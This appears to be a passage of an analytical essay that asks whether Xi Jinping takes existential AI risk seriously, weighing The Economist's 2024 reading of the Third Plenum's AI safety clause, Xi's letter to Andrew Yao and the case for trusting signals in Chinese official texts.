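
In August 2024 The Economist asked in a headline whether Xi was an "AI doomer", someone who believes that unchecked AI threatens human existence. It said he had sent his "clearest signal yet" that he took the doomers' concerns seriously. The evidence from Xi or the Party centre was the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety oversight, the study guide explaining the plenum's decision, and Xi's letter to the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

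In June 2024 Xi wrote a letter praising Yao's work on AI. Yao had been warning about AI in public for several years, and a month after the letter he said that it posed a greater existential risk to humans than nuclear or biological weapons. But he is also perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and he gave up a career in the United States to build an elite programme at Tsinghua University whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. A leader who cared only about training engineers would also have had good reason to write to him, so the letter would barely change the estimate in the Bayesian example.

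The other two pieces of evidence are closely related, because the guide explains the decision that contains the clause. The clause doesn't name the danger, and Xi's editing of the guide is hearsay, so they are weak evidence of a belief that AI might end humanity. A few weeks later, the China Media Project drew a safer conclusion from the same decision, that AI safety had moved up the Party's agenda, which could have happened for many reasons.

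That same week, Sheehan supplied most of a good defence of The Economist's reading by tracing how the fear might have reached Xi. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a paper about an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. The paper said the result would "inevitably" be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. In October 2023 Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan joined foreign scientists in warning of possible human extinction. Scientists often have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States, and official statements on AI safety became clearer as the scientists' warnings multiplied.

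None of this proves what Xi thinks, but several weak signals that agree are better evidence than any one of them. But the scientists did not all agree. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao argued that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety. If Xi was listening to both, he could have adopted either view.

The Economist's main point was also more modest than its headline: people in China disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Scientists such as Yao were on one side, and Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who compared AI development to the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons, was on the other. Some Westerners had argued that their own countries could not risk slowing down because nobody in China wanted to. The evidence against that claim did not depend on knowing what Xi privately thought, and it has held up well.

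Later events also partly support the article's reading of Xi, who spoke of "unprecedented" risks in 2025 and of loss of control in 2026. The article was less accurate about policy. It said the plenum's decision might lead to new restrictions on AI research, but none are publicly known. Sheehan had said that creating an institution like the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal than giving existing laboratories a role in testing. China announced its counterpart within months, but in spring 2025 ChinaTalk described it as mostly a "talk shop" for dealing with foreigners.

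### The case for trusting the signals

Xi needs his officials to understand what he wants, and the Party's about 100 million members learn this largely from the same published texts that foreigners read. If he filled those texts with fears he did not have, some officials would act on them. He could use internal documents to correct a few senior people, but he could hardly correct the whole system that way.

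British analysts used similar reasoning during the war to judge whether Germany's threats of secret weapons were real. They assumed that Goebbels would not mislead the German people about something so important, or promise revenge long before he could deliver it. A promise to one's own side is informative because breaking it is embarrassing. The analysts concluded that Germany did have some kind of new weapon, and that Goebbels would allow at most about three months between promise and attack. The CIA review rates their work above that of the American analysts.

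Study sessions have sometimes signaled action in advance, even when the readout could be mistaken for routine language. ChinaTalk points to a July 2023 session on the governance of military affairs, which preceded a wave of purges that removed nine generals that December.

Adding a new phrase to a top-level text takes a lot of work. The drafters have to get it past leaders and ministries that may disagree, and thousands of organisations then have to study it and decide what to do. Dropping a phrase is also awkward, since officials may take its disappearance for a change of policy. FBIS added a psychological reason to take such language seriously. People like their words and actions to be consistent, so a government's public statements tend to reveal its decisions and limit what it can do later. On this view, the 2024 plenum clause would matter even if nobody who voted for it was especially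 afraid of AI, because officials must eventually report that they have carried it out.

Miller argues that a report in the official media, unlike a rumour from Beijing, has a known source and reflects a political decision to publish, which analysts can study even if the report is untrue. Analysts who read these media closely noticed tensions between China and the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, well before the two countries split, and followed the signals that led to China's opening to the United States around 1970. Miller says the work takes "large files and long memories". On AI, the record begins in 2017 and contains no more than a page of Xi's own words about loss of control.
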